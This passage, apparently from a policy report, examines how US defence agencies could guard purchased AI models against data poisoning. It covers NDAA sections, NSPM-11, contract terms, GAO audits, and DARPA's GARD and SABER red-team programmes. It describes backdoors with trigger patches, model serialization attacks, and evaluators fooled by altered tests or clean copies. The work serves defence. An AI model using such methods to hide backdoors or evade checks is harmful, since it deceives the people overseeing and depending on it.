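Analysts can catch a planted document if the system shows them the documents behind each answer and they open them. In NPR's test, Meta's chatbot attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. An analyst who saw only the magazine's name would have been reassured. NPR also cites a study in which the listed sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

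Opening the source may not be enough either. Hershkovitz warns that people and AI systems can "reason from the same corrupted base". VIGINUM recorded that in December 2023, a French Wikipedia user added two of the network's articles as references on a page about a naval operation in the Red Sea. The articles had come from pro-Russian Telegram channels. If an analyst gets a claim from a chatbot, checks it on Wikipedia and then finds it on a news site, she appears to have three sources, but all of them may go back to one Telegram post.

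Intelligence services have long called this problem circular reporting. AI makes it harder to spot, because a fluent summary removes the odd phrasing and repeated wording that might have shown her the articles were copies. She needs to ask who could have known the fact first-hand, and to look for evidence outside the web, such as a satellite image of the monastery.

Hershkovitz recommends exercises that test how analysts behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable. An agency could plant a false report in a test copy of its document store, along with several rewritten versions, and count how many analysts trace them to a single origin before putting the claim in an assessment.

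## United States defence law and procurement: what the buyer of a model can demand

Most defences against poisoning need something the supplier holds, such as the model's weights, the training data or the records of where that data came from. An agency that does not secure these in the contract may never get them. The most directly relevant American law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, Congress's annual defence policy law, enacted on 18 December 2025. Sections 1512 and 1513 require the Pentagon to write security rules for AI, but they impose no obligations on suppliers until those rules are written.

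### What Congress ordered

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, the U.S. Congress (2025) told the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must address supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as well as tampering, theft and insider threats. It applies to a system's source code, its weights, the data used to develop it and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. Including the evaluation software makes sense because someone who can alter the test can hide a backdoor without changing the model.

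The Secretary must then change the Pentagon's contracting rules, or take similar action, to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon to follow the framework. The strictest requirements should give about as much protection as the government gives its own national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calls the provision "an important first".

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) deals with the Pentagon's security policy. It lists threats such as model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which a model file runs malicious code when someone loads it. It does not name data poisoning, but it calls for testing and monitoring standards that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". It also requires a report to Congress on gaps in current security. That report must cover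 unauthorised AI software and models from companies based in "foreign countries of concern", which would include many of the open-weight models staff might download.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) adds AI to the cybersecurity training of troops and civilian staff. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer to assess major AI systems.

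| Requirement | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon-wide policy on AI security | 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Progress update to Congress on the framework | 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on current practice and gaps | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| AI in cybersecurity training | 1515 | 18 December 2026 |
| Assessment of major AI systems | 1533 | 2028 |
| The framework itself | 1513 | None |
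| The rule for contractors | 1513 | None |

The two items that would do most to change what a supplier delivers are the ones without a deadline.

### What the Pentagon has issued

In early August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still due. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since delivered the report or finished the policy or the framework. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish these documents.

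Congress wanted the framework, as far as feasible, to extend the existing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) scheme, which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, due to start on 10 November, which may have made the framework harder to build. A contracting memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, lets buyers ask for self-assessments in the meantime. Contractors must still follow an older clause on safeguarding defence information and reporting cyber incidents, but a company could comply fully with it and still deliver a model trained on photographs from a dishonest broker.

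The Pentagon's other recent documents have different aims. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on guidance that took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October memo that supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A model poisoned to favour one side would presumably violate those directives, but the buyer would first have to notice the slant. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November a senior official described AI as a "fundamental requirement" in training cybersecurity staff.

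### What binds a supplier

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, goes further than the act in one respect. It directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. It also calls for baseline AI security practices and standard test methods, both due for internal review by 3 October.

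The order binds agencies, so a supplier feels it only through the contract. The same is true of most of the other documents.

| Type | Example | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sections 1512 and 1513 | The Secretary of Defense, and suppliers once a contracting rule exists |
| Presidential order | NSPM-11 | Government agencies |
| Contract terms | The clause on safeguarding defence information; anything else the buyer negotiates | The supplier that signs |
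| Guidance | The May 2025 allied advice on signing data and models | Nobody, unless a contract repeats it |
| Voluntary commitment | Letting the government test a model | The company, for as long as it chooses |

The NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary testing programme and wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its security guidance would also be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

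An agency can copy a paragraph of the allied guidance into its next contract without waiting for any of this, and the supplier that signs has to follow it.

### Buying a model that finds vehicles

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs part of Maven, a system that picks out possible military targets in images for people to assess. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, included Maven among 13 purchases that it studied in depth. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to account for their weekly deliveries. They have since added performance requirements, and they try out several vendors on small contracts before making larger purchases.

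A contract written with poisoning in mind would ask for more than good performance.

| Demand | What it does against poisoning | Why a vendor may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the training data | Lets the agency trace a bad batch and recall affected models | The data is a trade secret, or the records do not exist |
| Signed weights | Show whether anyone has altered the model since the vendor signed it | Little reason, if the vendor is handing over the files anyway |
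| Independent tests on hidden images | Expose general damage, and a backdoor if the trigger happens to appear | Cost and delay |
| Access to the weights | Allows scans for backdoors and comparison of one version with the next | The weights are the vendor's main asset |

The agency's bargaining power depends partly on who paid for the work. GAO explains that the government's rights can vary with how a company developed and funded its product. If the agency pays people to label 100,000 satellite images, it is in a good position to keep the images, the labels and the record of who made them. A vendor that built its base model with its own money may offer only a standard commercial licence.

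Some officials in charge of established AI purchases told GAO that the government should care more about owning data than algorithms. Owning data also helps defend against poisoning, because an agency with its own trusted data can retrain a model with another supplier. But the agency has to decide early which rights it needs. Disaster-relief officials told GAO that they could not share a model's results with other agencies because they had not obtained the rights when they awarded the contract. Maven's staff held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training.

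Most of the contracts in GAO's sample were for services. If the vendor runs the vehicle model on its own servers, the agency has no files to scan. The agency could ask to have its own specialists scan the weights on the vendor's premises. Letting the vendor run the scan would be cheaper, but a dishonest vendor could scan a clean copy.

Standard terms might help a small agency that lacks the expertise to negotiate all this. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that section 6602 of the same act requires model contract terms for the intelligence agencies, covering data rights and dataset requirements. These terms are also meant to reduce dependence on proprietary information.

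A buyer can also reject an offer, though this is harder when only one company has a model that works. The Army rejected an offer of targeting software at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and is looking for cheaper licences.

### Approval, and the first update

Before signing, the agency should test the model on pictures the vendor has never seen. The White House budget office, in guidance summarised by GAO, recommends that vendors have no access to the test data and that the data resemble real use as closely as possible. Withholding the data stops a vendor from tuning its model to the test. But the test can still miss a backdoor if none of the pictures contains its trigger, so the agency would also need to scan the model's weights or have a separate team try to make the model fail.

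The same guidance says an appropriate official should authorise the system before anyone uses it. The guidance may not strictly apply to a surveillance model, because NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for national security systems, which is to follow the civilian rules where appropriate. Under NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, but they would rely on whatever evidence the technical staff gave them.

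Suppose the vendor retrains the model on new images six months later. Anyone who corrupted those images could introduce a backdoor that was not in the version the agency approved. NSPM-11 requires the government's approval for a material change but does not define "material". A vendor might call retraining routine maintenance, so the contract should say that any change to the weights counts as material.

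The contract could also list the hash of the approved version, and the agency could set its software to load only that version. For each update, the vendor would supply a new signed file and a record of the added data. The agency would repeat its hidden tests, compare the new weights with the old ones, and keep the old version in case it had to revert. An agency that rents the model as a service cannot check the hash itself. It can require the vendor to keep the approved version running until the agency accepts a new one, but it has to trust the vendor to comply.

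These terms have to be in the contract from the start. Officials on one disaster-planning project told GAO that they had used an existing contract to save time and could not make the vendor carry out tests after the award.

### People, tools and test data

Officials at all five agencies that GAO examined, including the Defense Department, said they had too little access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. All five also had trouble deciding how to test AI. NIST staff told the auditors that well-defined universal tests do not exist yet, because AI services vary so much. The Defense Department did not require officials to record what they learned from each purchase, so later buyers might repeat the mistakes made on Maven. It has agreed to change this.

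The Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), which oversees realistic testing of major weapons, has shrunk. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The office's programme for assessing cybersecurity went from ten posts to five, then back up to nine. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. According to GAO, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The staffing figures cover testing of all kinds of weapons, so they do not show how many people could test an AI model for backdoors, but an office short of experts is unlikely to have many in such a new specialty.

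The Pentagon's controls on incoming data also have gaps. Advana, its central data store, takes in data from 437 systems. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) found that the Pentagon's AI office had not put in place several of the required interface controls, which check data passing from one system to another, MeriTalk reports. The AI office's superiors agreed to act on two recommendations. The audit did not report poisoning, and Advana holds business and other records for analysis rather than training photographs for Maven. Still, the Pentagon is poorly placed to demand complete records from a vendor if it does not fully control what enters its own store.

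Test data may become easier to share. For the 2027 defence act, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a central repository of test facilities and other test assets, with regional hubs. NSPM-11 also calls for an AI test range for national security, if Congress funds it.

### GARD and SABER: learning to attack the Pentagon's own systems

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to find defences against both evasion and poisoning. It produced free software, including Armory, which lets researchers test different attacks and defences under the same conditions. GARD has ended, and DARPA passed its results to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024.

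Its successor in this area, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), moves from the laboratory to equipment in the field. DARPA says that researchers have mostly tested poisoning and other attacks under controlled conditions, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. It concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Such systems are spreading rapidly despite this uncertainty, which supports the TrojAI final report's call for AI red teams, groups that attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses.

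DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that the agency plans to form a model red team from several contractors with different skills, which can include conventional hacking. The test systems include a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider several sensors at once because fooling one camera may achieve little if another sensor still gives accurate readings.

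DARPA will also vary how much the team knows about the system it is attacking. If attackers do far better when they have the model's weights, agencies have a stronger reason to keep the weights secret, and vendors have a better argument for limiting who can inspect them.

Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, told DARPA that the least explored question is how an enemy might combine different attacks to cause real harm. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. The contract seems to be the programme's latest public milestone, so buyers cannot yet rely on SABER's methods.

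### Data that no vendor supplies

A good contract covers the data a vendor trains on, but a surveillance system takes in new data every day. Bresnick and Probasco argued in the online journal Lawfare in November 2026 that this makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They note that armed forces now widely use AI to analyse large amounts of data and guide decisions, and that even Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases. An enemy gains more from corrupting the data as commanders rely more on this analysis.

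They also expect serious consequences for civilians. Armies and companies often use the same data sources, so if a navy fed false positions into public ship-tracking data to mislead an enemy's AI, it would also mislead a shipping company using that data.

Armies used dummy tanks to fool human analysts long before AI, and the argument is about incentives rather than any confirmed attack on a military model. But it shows a limit of section 1513, whose definition of AI technology includes "data used in the development of such system" and does not mention data the system reads later. The Pentagon could still cover live data under the section's broader language on tampering. If it does not, the contractor rule might protect the vehicle model's training images but not the daily feeds an analyst's system uses to reach its conclusions.

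### Whether approval is too slow or too fast

The case for speed rests on real delays. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that ordinary federal contracts can take two years, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) puts the expected average time for major weapons programmes to deliver their first capability at about 12 years, up from 10 in 2019. In NSPM-11, the White House blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing AI adoption while competitors fielded their own systems. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

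The Pentagon's target is 30 days, much shorter than two years. A January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026) sets this "AI Model Parity" requirement to keep military models level with commercial ones. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) discusses the requirement alongside the security duties in the 2026 act. Speed can help security, since an agency that can bring in a new model within a month can also replace a suspect one quickly.

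Critics can point to Maven, where the rush to buy left officials without the terms they needed. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the middle tier, one of the faster routes for buying weapons, falls outside the test office's formal mandate. In November 2025 the Secretary ordered less test oversight as part of a plan to field weapons sooner.

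GAO doubts that testing causes most of the delay. Programmes often begin with unrealistic plans, and tests reveal the problems. GAO recommends involving testers from the start and testing repeatedly in small steps, which it expects to be faster and safer. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

Congress left the choice to the Secretary. When writing the contractor rule under section 1513, the Secretary must weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

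For detecting poisoning, the length of a review matters less than which tests it includes. A two-year approval based on accuracy tests would still miss a trigger patch, whereas some of TrojAI's detectors scanned a model in minutes. An agency could check most updates within 30 days if it already had the weights, several scanners and a hidden set of test images, but not if it had to negotiate for the weights each time. The cuts to the test office are hard to reconcile with the 30-day target, because fast checks depend on people who have prepared them in advance.

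Britain relies more on direct instructions to its own officials. The Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires each main part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. British project teams therefore have a named person to answer to and don't have to wait for a new contracting rule. But the directive governs the ministry, so a British buyer still has to get a vendor's weights or data records through the contract.
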